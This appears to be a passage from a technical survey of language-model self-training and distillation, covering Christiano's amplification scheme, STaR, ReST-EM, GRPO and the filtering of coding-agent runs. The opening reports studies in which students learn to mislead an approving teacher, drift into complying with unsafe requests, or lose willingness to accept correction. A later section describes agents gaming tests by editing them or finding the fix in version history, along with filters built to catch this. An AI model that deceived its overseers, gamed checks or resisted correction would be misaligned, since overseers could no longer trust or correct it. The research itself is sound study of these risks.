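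Christiano proposed three ways to catch bad behaviour that ordinary training misses: searching for inputs that trigger it, proving mathematically that it cannot occur, and inspecting what happens inside the network. He considered all three very difficult. He wrote that if none of them worked, he would seriously doubt whether people could build aligned machine-learning systems at all.

In distillation, the 2018 network copied its teacher's answers, but Christiano told Nguyen he preferred to train the student to maximise the teacher's approval. Such a student could find better actions than any its teacher had demonstrated. It could also learn to win approval by misleading the teacher, which would bring back part of the problem with rewards that the scheme was supposed to avoid.

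Researchers have since tested whether language models keep their behaviour when they repeatedly learn from their own outputs. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) added a short, harmless remark, such as "Excellent", to a model's prompt and used its answers to teach a student copy to respond the same way without the remark. The student then became the next teacher. Training used 20 harmful requests that the model at first refused or answered safely. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, the share Qwen3 14B complied with rose from 31% to 97%, while its performance on mathematics and instruction-following held up.

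The result is evidence against assuming that small, harmless-looking steps add up to a harmless change. It is less direct evidence about Christiano's scheme, because no stronger overseer inspected the students and because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report results from the stage of training at which misalignment was greatest. Training on specially selected harmless prompts produced the effect, but training on randomly generated ones did not.

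In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues found much more stability. They gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When every model started from the original weights, the traits usually stayed constant or faded. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 showed a marked increase. Traits did grow reliably when each model started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer its predecessor's outputs to the original model's.

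Abdel Sadek and colleagues also kept updating the same weights, so starting each student afresh may be a partial safeguard. But in Christiano's scheme, fading would also be a failure, because a student could lose its willingness to accept correction, as Roe and colleagues' models lost their optimism. Bad aims can also survive copying. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored it.

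## Self-training on checked answers: STaR and its successors

Many mathematics problems come with an answer key that can be used to check a language model's attempts, much as the final score is used to evaluate AlphaGo Zero's games. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used answer keys as the verifier in a repeated training loop.

### The STaR algorithm

STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. It starts with a pre-trained model M, a large set of questions with answers but no explanations, and about ten worked examples. Each worked example gives a rationale, meaning a step-by-step explanation, before its answer. M₀ is M itself, and round n has five steps:

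1. Mₙ₋₁ reads each question after the worked examples and writes a rationale and an answer.
2. Mₙ₋₁ tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint, and writes reasoning towards it. This step is called rationalisation.
3. A program keeps every rationale from step 1 that ended in the right answer.
4. For questions that the model got wrong in step 1, the program keeps the rationale from step 2 if it ended in the right answer. It deletes the hint, as if the model had reasoned without it.
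5. The original model M trains on both sets of rationales and becomes Mₙ.

The loop stops when accuracy no longer improves. Each round restarts from M instead of training Mₙ₋₁ further, which is meant to prevent overfitting. In step 1 the model makes only one attempt per question, so almost all of the scaffolded teacher's advantage comes from the answer key.

Without rationalisation, a question that the model fails adds nothing to the training data, and the model stops improving once it solves no new questions. In one worked example of rationalisation, the prompt asks where people put their grapes just before checking out, marks "grocery cart" as the correct answer, and gives an argument for it. The model then writes an argument for the marked answer to a new question.

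Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Their benchmarks included CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on answers without rationales | 60.0% | 5.8% |
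| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on the answers alone. Rationalisation barely helped on GSM8K, where it supplied usable rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions.

The third task was adding two numbers. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and almost none on longer ones. Without rationalisation, it generally mastered one length before making progress on the next. With rationalisation, it learned several lengths at once, and after 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of sums of up to five digits. This improvement suggests compounding but doesn't establish it, because the starting scores come from single attempts and don't measure what GPT-J could have solved with many.

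The loop needs a model that sometimes reaches correct answers through sound reasoning. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, half of random guesses pass the filter, whatever the reasoning. Sampling more varied answers also let through more bad reasoning that ended in correct answers, and made the trained models worse.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM

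Later methods replaced STaR's single attempt with many varied ones. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which a model first trains on human solutions to GSM8K and then writes 100 solutions to each training question. A program removes solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation. From the rest, it keeps one solution for each distinct list of equations, so that the training set does not fill up with near-copies. The pre-trained model then trains on both the human and the generated solutions.

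One round raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 35.9% to 41.7%. The accuracy of the 33-billion-parameter version barely changed, going from 54.6% to 54.5%. The larger model produced more correct solutions per training question than the smaller one (89 against 53), but fewer distinct ones (2.8 against 5.3). A stronger model can therefore be a worse source of new training data on the same questions. Pooling solutions from several models raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%, though it was then learning partly from larger models.

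In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) repeated the cycle with Google's PaLM 2 models and called their method ReST-EM. In each round, the model generated 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition math problems, or 64 to each problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks. Like STaR, ReST-EM restarted training from the base model each round.

On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising at a steady rate, a sign of overfitting. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, the second round lowered the test score. In Strozzi's text-editing experiment, the average gain on the easier tasks also shrank, from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second.

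Singh and colleagues also ran something close to a fair control for the effect of repeated rounds. They drew three times as many solutions from the base model and trained on them in a single round. This scored 40.3%, 1.6 points below three separate rounds. The difference is weak evidence that the later models were better sources of data than the base model, because the team lacked the resources to repeat its runs, and in another test a model trained on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000.

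In both studies, a majority-voting scaffold still beat the student's single answer, and voting also improved the student's score. On MATH, the PaLM 2 base model scored 44.0% with voting over the final answers of 64 samples, while the student scored 41.9% with a single answer and 48.8% with voting. LLaMA-7B scored 48.7% with voting before RFT. After RFT, it scored 41.7% with a single answer and 52.7% with voting.

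### The loop as expectation-maximisation

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution that leads to a known answer.

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to question x, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The chance of success on the question is P(x) = Σ p(y|x) r(x,y), summed over all possible solutions. Training should raise log P(x), but nobody can add up every possible text. For any probability distribution q over accepted solutions, however,

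log P(x) = log Σ q(y) · [p(y|x) / q(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) log [p(y|x) / q(y)]

because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The method raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps.

The E-step keeps the model fixed and chooses the best q, which is q(y) = p(y|x) r(x,y) / P(x). With this q, the two sides are equal. This q is the model's distribution with the rejected solutions removed and the rest scaled up to total 1, and rejection sampling draws from exactly this distribution.

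The M-step keeps q fixed and changes the model to maximise Σ q(y) log p(y|x), which is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted solutions. Since the lower bound equalled log P(x) before the M-step and has not fallen, log P(x) cannot have fallen either.

Suppose a model writes one correct solution 20% of the time, another 10% of the time, and a wrong solution the rest of the time. The E-step gives the correct solutions weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A perfect M-step would make the model write them with those probabilities and never write a wrong one. The first solution would still be twice as common as the second, and any solution that had zero probability before would still have zero.

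A second round on the same question would then change nothing. More rounds can help only because real training is imperfect, or because learning from some questions lets the model solve others that it had failed on every attempt. The guarantee also applies only to the training questions and to exact steps, so the test score can still fall, as it did on APPS.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues instead read STaR as an approximate policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights in the direction that most increases its expected reward. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is P(x), and its gradient is

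∇P(x) = E[r(x,y) ∇log p(y|x)] = P(x) · E[∇log p(y|x), given that y is accepted]

The average in the middle is over everything the model writes, but failures have zero reward and contribute nothing to it. It therefore equals the gradient of fine-tuning on accepted solutions, multiplied by the success rate. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same relation for samples from a search-improved version of the model.

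The match is exact only while the samples come from the model's current weights. STaR takes many training steps on one batch of samples, so the model drifts from the version that generated them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered data still raises a lower bound on the expected reward. If u is the factor by which training has changed a solution's probability, the bound replaces u with 1 + log u. The two are equal when training starts, at u = 1, but once a solution is three times as likely, the bound uses about 2.1 instead of 3. Old samples therefore become a poorer guide as training continues.

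### Why easy tasks dominate the data

Suppose a model makes four attempts at each task. An easy task that it solves 90% of the time yields 3.6 accepted answers on average, and a hard one that it solves 5% of the time yields 0.2. If the two kinds are equally common, hard tasks supply only about 5% of the training examples (0.2 out of every 3.8), and about four out of five hard tasks supply none.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set that other researchers had built by rejection sampling. The set contained no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest MATH problems.

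The bias comes from pooling the accepted answers. In the expectation-maximisation derivation, q adds up to 1 for every question, so all questions count equally, whereas in a pooled dataset each question counts in proportion to P(x), as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes explicit. Pooling therefore raises the average success rate, while equal weighting raises the average logarithm of the success rate. On the logarithmic scale, going from 5% to 10% counts as much as going from 45% to 90%.

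The simplest correction is to cap the number of answers kept per question. ReST-EM kept at most ten. With 64 attempts at each of the example tasks, this cap would reduce the easy task's accepted answers from about 58 to ten. The hard task would keep its three or so, which would then make up nearly a quarter of the total. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, reports a score of 51.2 when the model trained on every correct response and 67.2 with a cap of five per question.

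A cap does not help with questions that have no accepted answer. Tong and colleagues instead kept sampling until nearly every problem had either a set number of correct solutions or a number that grew with its difficulty. Getting four correct solutions would take about 4.4 attempts on the easy task above and 80 on the hard one. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples in stages, giving unsolved problems 2 attempts, then 10, then 100.

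Favouring hard problems raised Llama3-8B's score on MATH from 39.7% to 46.6% with the same amount of training data. Generating the solutions took about 150 million samples from a different model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL. Two stronger student models gained only about one point on average across six tests.

Rationalisation is another way to cover hard questions. Singh and colleagues rejected it because, in their early tests, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) still uses it where an answer key alone is not enough to tell whether an output is correct.

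Adding harder problems to the training set does not always improve a model's accuracy. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model trained by reinforcement learning on the three easiest levels of MATH solved 29.0% of level-four problems, compared with 24.9% when it trained on all five.

### What reinforcement learning changed

From 2025, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaced much of the filtered self-training used to teach models to reason. It uses the same verifiers, but it also learns from failures and draws new samples throughout training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularized one version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

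GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If three are right, each right answer gets about +0.6 and the wrong one gets about −1.7. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A right answer therefore counts about three times as much when it is the only one in four as when it is one of three, and a group that is all right or all wrong has no effect.

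DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by this method without prior fine-tuning, and its score on a 2024 competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It generated 8,192 answers at a time and trained on each once before generating more.

Two studies compared GRPO with filtering. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems and a seven-billion-parameter model. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used a synthetic counting task and a four-billion-parameter model.

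| | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6% | 67.3% |
| Filtering, all samples from the base model | not tested | 66.9% |
| Filtering, with new samples during training | 52.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 77.8% |

In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, filtering with frequent new samples came close to GRPO, and a refined version that corrected for outdated samples reached 56.1%. Training only on correct answers brought faster progress than GRPO at first, but the model's outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook this method. Chaudhry's three rounds of filtering closed only about 30% of the gap between a single round and GRPO. GRPO drew new samples at each of 300 steps, so its advantage in that comparison could come from fresh samples, from training on failures, or from both. Together, the results suggest that fresh samples account for much of GRPO's advantage,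 although the tasks and models differ.

Most of GRPO's gain in Chaudhry's test came from hard problems. When both methods trained on a mixture of difficulties, hard problems made up about a third of the mixture but accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that filtering kept. GRPO raised accuracy on hard test problems from 29% to 58%, while filtering barely changed it. Even so, the base model could already solve 98% of a sample of the test problems within 64 attempts.

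Failures may also contain information that a right-or-wrong reward misses. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that a model makes a wider range of mistakes on harder problems, and filtering discards all of these mistakes.

### Filtering between stages of reinforcement learning

Developers still use filtered self-training to turn what a model learned by reinforcement learning into a cleaner dataset. DeepSeek did this twice while building DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The team therefore kept some of its correct, readable solutions, had people and another model rewrite them, and trained a new model on the results before applying reinforcement learning to it.

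Near the end of that training, the team sampled several responses to each prompt in a large set and kept only the correct ones. Some prompts had answers too varied for a simple rule to check, so an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the responses with reference answers. The team also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other general tasks.

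*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the next fine-tuning stage started again from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. As in STaR and ReST-EM, the gains passed to the new model through its training data rather than through the earlier model's weights. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed.

Other developers adopted similar recipes, including Alibaba for its larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo 7B, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents in the physical world. The model's training also places rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning and restarts from a pre-trained checkpoint. The developers draw four attempts per question, have a language model judge the reasoning, and favour questions on which the remaining attempts agree. Checking for agreement, like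 voting among copies in Christiano's scheme, misses mistakes that the attempts share. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that when a model judges its own outputs, the benefit of filtering disappears within a few rounds.

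## Turning agent runs into training data

Developers can filter an agent's trajectories the way STaR filters solutions to math problems, by training only on those that succeed. But a trajectory can have hundreds of steps and mixes the model's writing with the environment's responses, so developers must also decide which parts the student should learn to reproduce.

Many projects train the student on trajectories from a stronger model. A result is evidence about self-improvement only if the trajectories came from a self-teacher, meaning the student's own base model running in a scaffold.

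### From an issue to a passing run

Suppose a user reports that a calendar library crashes on 29 February, and the maintainers later fix the bug and add a test for it. To turn this into a training task, a developer restores the code to its state before the fix and gives the agent the report, but not the fix or the new test. *SERA* (2026) explains that SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for such tasks, requires the agent's patch to make the failing tests pass without breaking any test that passed before.

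Each task needs a working copy of old software, with the right version of everything it depends on. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 64,689 issues but got working environments for only 2,438, from 11 Python projects. The work took about 200 hours of human labour and 10,000 processor-core hours.

Test results can also be misleading. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249. They ran the tests 50 times and dropped tasks whose results varied. They also dropped tasks whose tests required a name that the issue never mentioned, since an agent could pass only by guessing it.

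The agent then attempts each task many times in a scaffold that gives it a command line, a file editor and a way to submit its patch. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes making 3 to 12 attempts per issue, which also show how hard each issue is. Golubev and colleagues made ten attempts per task with Qwen2.5-72B and kept the 6,548 runs that passed, about 9% of the total.

An agent can pass the tests without solving the problem, either by finding the maintainers' fix in the project's version history or by editing the tests. For *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that checks every shell command in a run and discards the run if a command could reveal the fix. They also discarded runs in which the agent altered the tests, repeatedly misused tools or hit the step limit, even if the final patch was correct.

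### Cutting long runs into windows

Suppose one passing run on the calendar bug has 100 steps, but the student can train on only 40 at a time. Keeping only the first 40 would leave out the fix. According to *CUA-Gym* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, cutting off the end removes the steps that decide whether a run succeeds and biases the student towards the early steps.

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts a run into overlapping windows and puts the task description at the start of each. With an overlap of ten steps, the example gives windows of steps 1–40, 31–70 and 61–100. Steps 31–40 and 61–70 appear twice, so they count twice in training under the team's formula. Training on such windows, with the stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the teacher, raised a model's score on reproducing research papers from 38.6 to 55.9. The baseline had not trained on the long runs,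 so the gain doesn't show how much the windows themselves contributed.

Some agents manage their own memory, which affects where their runs should be split into training examples. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the agent can clear its history and continue from a saved summary. The paper splits runs at these resets, and each example after a reset opens with the system prompt, the question and the summary, as it would in use. The 3,173 runs contained 509 resets and so became 3,682 examples. Joining the pieces into one conversation would have trained the model on a history it never sees in use. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) similarly replaces old screenshots with a placeholder both in training and in use.

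### Which tokens count

Within each window, the student trains only on what the agent wrote, as in the basic cycle. Practitioners call this loss masking. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, write the loss, the quantity that training minimises, in a form equivalent to

L = −Σₜ wₜ Σⱼ log p(aₜⱼ | everything before it)

where aₜⱼ is token j of the agent's output at step t, and the weight wₜ is 1 for steps the student should imitate and 0 for the rest. File contents, error messages and search results have no term of their own.

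In the calendar example, the agent might write a 40-token command to run the tests, receive 2,000 tokens of error messages, and write 150 tokens of reasoning and code in reply. Masking limits the loss to the 190 of these 2,190 tokens that the agent wrote. Without it, over 90% of the loss terms would be for predicting error messages, which the environment will always supply.

The share is even smaller in *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), which trains agents to generate and develop research hypotheses. Only 6.2 million of its 291 million tokens count toward the loss, partly because the loss also excludes many of the agents' own outputs. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) train a coding model only on its actions, such as tool calls and the decision to stop, and use a penalty to keep its reasoning close to the base model's. They argue that a capable model often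 fails a long task because of a few wrong actions, such as repeating a failed step, rather than poor reasoning.

### Mistakes in good runs and good steps in bad ones

In the passing run on the calendar bug, the agent may first edit the wrong file, see the test fail, reverse the edit and then find the right place. Dropping every run with a mistake would leave no examples of recovery, but training on every step would also teach the model to make the wrong edit. A compromise is to keep the mistake in the history but set its weight in the training loss to 0. Golubev and colleagues did this for commands that the scaffold rejected as malformed.

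Less obvious mistakes need a judge to identify them. Slinko and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step of 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from a stronger teacher model. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different selections of this data and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks.

| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved within seven |
|---|---|---|
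| None (base model) | 7.0% | not reported |
| Successful runs | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Failed runs | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Both | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Training on failed runs alone produced 90% of the improvement that training on successful runs did. This suggests that the student probably learned mostly how to work in the scaffold: how to call the tools, search a codebase and test a change. A run can demonstrate all of these skills even if its final patch is wrong.

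Adding masked failed runs to the successful ones doubled the number of training runs. This raised the success rate by 1.3 points on a single attempt but did not raise it within seven attempts. Masking steps in successful runs hurt performance, perhaps because the judge was unreliable. In a check against human labels, the judge identified only 28% of the harmful steps, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful.

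*Motif 3* (2026) describes using a preliminary model to find the decisions in failed runs where the agent was likely to go wrong, and adding those decisions to the training data. Developers can also use failed runs to train a verifier, which needs examples of both successes and failures.

Even a run without mistakes can contain unnecessary work. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that a test result doesn't show which steps helped or whether the run was longer than necessary. Selecting for helpful steps and concise runs, with separate models as teachers, raised scores by up to 10.8 points over training on runs filtered by result alone, and cut the cost per task by about 15%. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested directly whether a search agent needed its second search. They kept a stronger model's two-search run only if that model got the question wrong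 when limited to one search. The student also trained on its own correct single-search runs.

### Parallel sub-agents

Some scaffolds let a main agent hand parts of a task to several copies that work at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) represents such a run as a graph of events in which agents start, delegate, report back and stop. But supervised fine-tuning needs text in a single order.

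In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn each sub-agent's run into a separate training example, starting from the instructions the sub-agent received, rather than merging the parallel histories. In the main agent's example, those instructions count towards the loss because the main agent wrote them. The sub-agent's report is masked like any other tool output, and the searches behind it don't appear. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) keeps histories separate in the same way and adds a report to the main history only after a verifier has checked it.

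Deciding which sub-agent runs to keep is harder. Lan and colleagues keep a run only if the main agent's final answer was right. This rule discards good searches from projects that failed for other reasons, and it can keep a poor search if the main agent worked around it.

Lan and colleagues' base model never delegated, even inside the scaffold, so its own runs could not have supplied examples of delegation. After training on other models' examples, its score on BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, rose from about 43.4% to 68.1%.

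### Whether the scaffold's instructions stay in the prompt

A scaffold usually starts by giving the model instructions, such as advice to reproduce a bug before fixing it. If these instructions stay in the training examples, as they do in Slinko and colleagues' data, the student learns to act well when it is given them. Removing them from the examples trains the student to act the same way without them, a method called context distillation.

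Removing extra context from a run before training on it is safer when that context is general advice than when it is facts. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, gave a search agent snippets of evidence for 50 questions. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 82%, and its average run shrank from 17.7 turns to 3.5. A model trained to copy those short runs without the snippets would learn to stop searching before it had found the evidence. The team therefore used the copy of the agent that saw the snippets only to adjust how much each step of a failed run counted in reinforcement learning.

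Prompts that appear partway through a run can matter too. Lan and colleagues used a scaffold that tells an agent to answer immediately when it nears its context limit. They kept the runs containing this instruction so that the student would know how to respond to it.

### SWE-Gym with stronger teachers

Pan and colleagues first used stronger models as teachers. They ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Gym tasks in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, and collected 491 successful runs on 294 tasks. The runs averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens.

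Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on these runs raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved in the same scaffold from 1.8% to 10.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version, from 4.0% to 16.4% for the 14-billion version and from 7.0% to 20.6% for the 32-billion version. None of the training tasks came from the benchmark's projects. Part of the improvement was that the smallest model repeated the same action three times in a row in 21.0% of its runs, down from 39.6% before training.

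Scores were still rising with the number of runs when the data ran out. The team also trained a verifier on successful and failed runs and used it to choose among the largest student's 16 attempts at each task. The chosen attempt was right on 32.0% of tasks, although at least one of the 16 was right on 42.8%.

### SWE-Gym with the model's own runs

Pan and colleagues then had the trained 32-billion-parameter model attempt each SWE-Gym task six times, which yielded 868 verified successful runs. They added these to the original 491, more than doubling the data, and trained the base model again. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training a model on its own outputs, because the model that produced the new runs had already learned from GPT-4o and Claude.

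A second experiment trained the model on its own runs, without a stronger teacher. The model worked in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads it through fixed stages and leaves it fewer decisions to make. In each round, it attempted 230 easier SWE-Gym tasks 30 times each, and the team fine-tuned it on successful runs. The scores below are for the model running in this scaffold on SWE-bench Lite. A run that changed no code counts as an empty patch.

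| | 7B: solved | 7B: empty patches | 32B: solved | 32B: empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.0% | 56.3% | 19.0% | 24.3% |
| After round 1 | 9.0% | 29.0% | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| After round 2 | 10.0% | 23.3% | 19.7% | 9.7% |

On 300 tasks, the smaller model went from solving 21 to solving 27 after one round of training and 30 after two. The larger went from 57 to 59 after the first round and stayed there. In the second round it submitted a patch more often, which nearly halved the number of empty patches, but it solved no more tasks. Further rounds brought negligible gains. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the scaffold's narrow choice of actions and the training method. The comparison between sizes is also imperfect, because they updated all the weights of the smaller model but used for the larger a partial method that takes less compute.

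Easy tasks dominated this data, as they do in mathematics. The team kept at most two runs per task, preferring shorter ones. In a test with the 7B model, training on the remaining 62 runs gave a score of 9.7%, compared with 9.3% for all 172 runs. The difference is a single task, so the main benefit was faster training.

### Larger datasets and a stronger self-teacher

Later projects collected hundreds of times as many runs. Ahmad and colleagues released 207,489 runs, of which 65,244 solved their issue. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* contains 258,000, of which 155,000 passed the tests. Qwen3-Coder-480B produced the CoderForge runs in OpenHands, according to *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains verifiers on both passing and failing runs.

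The table compares them with SWE-Gym and with Golubev and colleagues' 6,548 runs, which were generated by the same model that was then trained on them. All scores are for single attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

| | Source of the runs | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Stronger: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Stronger: MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 50.0% | 60.2% |
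| Together AI | Stronger: Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 59.4% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Self-teacher | Qwen2.5-72B | 11.4% | 20.5% |

Of the four gains, only the one Golubev and colleagues report bears on self-improvement. It is much larger than the gains from SWE-Gym's self-teachers, but much of it may have come simply from teaching the model to format commands correctly. Wrongly formatted commands were the base model's main weakness, and training on valid commands from successful runs would correct this.

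Correct formatting can also help a model solve new tasks. The share of tasks that Golubev and colleagues' model solved within ten attempts rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, so training did more than make it reliable on tasks it could already solve in ten tries. Reinforcement learning on the model's own new runs then raised its single-attempt score to 39.0%, above the base model's 31.0% with ten attempts. These results don't show how many tasks the base model could have solved with hundreds of attempts.

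## Ways of copying the teacher: imitation, on-policy distillation and context distillation

Most of the agents in the previous section learned by imitation, which means the student trained on finished runs and took no actions until training was over. Developers can instead let the student act during training and use the teacher to judge what it did. Recent theory suggests that the benefit of doing this depends more on how reliable the teacher is and whether the student can represent the teacher's behaviour than on the length of the task, although researchers long assumed that the benefit was greatest on long tasks.

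### Compounding errors and DAgger

A student trained by imitation learns only from situations its teacher got into. Suppose every passing run on the calendar bug goes straight to the right file. A student that opens the wrong one has a history unlike any in its training data. This makes it more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where researchers call it compounding errors.

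Suppose a task has T steps and the student has a probability ε of acting wrongly at each step, measured in the situations the teacher encounters. In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, so a mistake at step t leads to about T − t wrong steps. Adding up ε(T − t) over the whole task gives about εT²/2, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the number of wrong steps. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bound for imitation as O(T²ε).

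DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples. The student attempts the task, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. The student then retrains on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the procedure repeats. The bound becomes O(μTε), where μ is small if the teacher can recover from a wrong action with little loss. With ε = 0.1%, T = 100 and μ = 3, and ignoring constant factors, imitation could lose 10 steps and DAgger 0.3. At T = 200, the figures are 40 and 0.6.

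On-policy distillation requires a teacher that is available throughout training and can act sensibly after the student's mistakes. If the teacher's advantage comes from search or repeated attempts, each label requires another run of the scaffold.

### When imitation is enough

A student need not do as badly as the quadratic bound allows. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier proof by Foster and colleagues that imitation does not have to get harder as runs get longer. Suppose the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly and trains on n complete runs with the usual log-probability loss. The distance between the student's and the teacher's distributions of complete runs is then at most a constant times log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of behaviours the student could have learned and δ is the allowed chance of failure.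 This bound does not depend on the run length T. The loss fits the probability of whole runs, and a student whose whole runs resemble the teacher's rarely drifts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. They made each teacher by training a small model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original model to copy it. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could certainly represent the teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions matched the teacher's accuracy, and training on the student's own attempts was neither more accurate nor faster. But when the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of GSM8K, a three-billion-parameter student remained well below the teacher's accuracy after fine-tuning.

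Imitation can fail even on a one-step task when the student cannot represent the teacher's behavior. Suppose a large teacher writes a terse solution 99% of the time and a longhand one 1% of the time, and a small student can learn only the longhand. A thousand teacher samples contain about ten useful examples. If the student instead writes its own longhand solutions, each one can be scored by the probability the teacher assigns to it. This helps only if the teacher's preferences agree with the real reward, or differ from it in ways the student could not reproduce anyway.

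In the basic cycle, the teacher and the student start from the same weights, but the teacher also has a scaffold. Imitation may not be enough, because the student may be unable to do in one pass what the teacher does in many.

Sriraman and colleagues study a different obstacle, a teacher that takes a bad action with probability η at each of T steps. The student has to learn the teacher's good behaviour without the noise. If it learns only from recorded runs, the data it needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^T once η exceeds about 1/T. With 5% noise, that factor is about 170 for 100 steps and 28,500 for 200. If the student can act and consult the noisy teacher, the data it needs grows at most as T², so doubling the number of steps multiplies this upper bound by four. This result assumes the student knows how the noise works, but a related one covers unknown noise when the teacher, without noise,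 would always take the same action in a given situation.

When teacher and student share an architecture, Sriraman and colleagues report that on-policy training often works better in practice, while Zhang and colleagues found no advantage. Noisier teachers could explain the difference. A noisy teacher is probably the more realistic assumption in agent training, where even passing runs contain mistakes.

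### On-policy distillation

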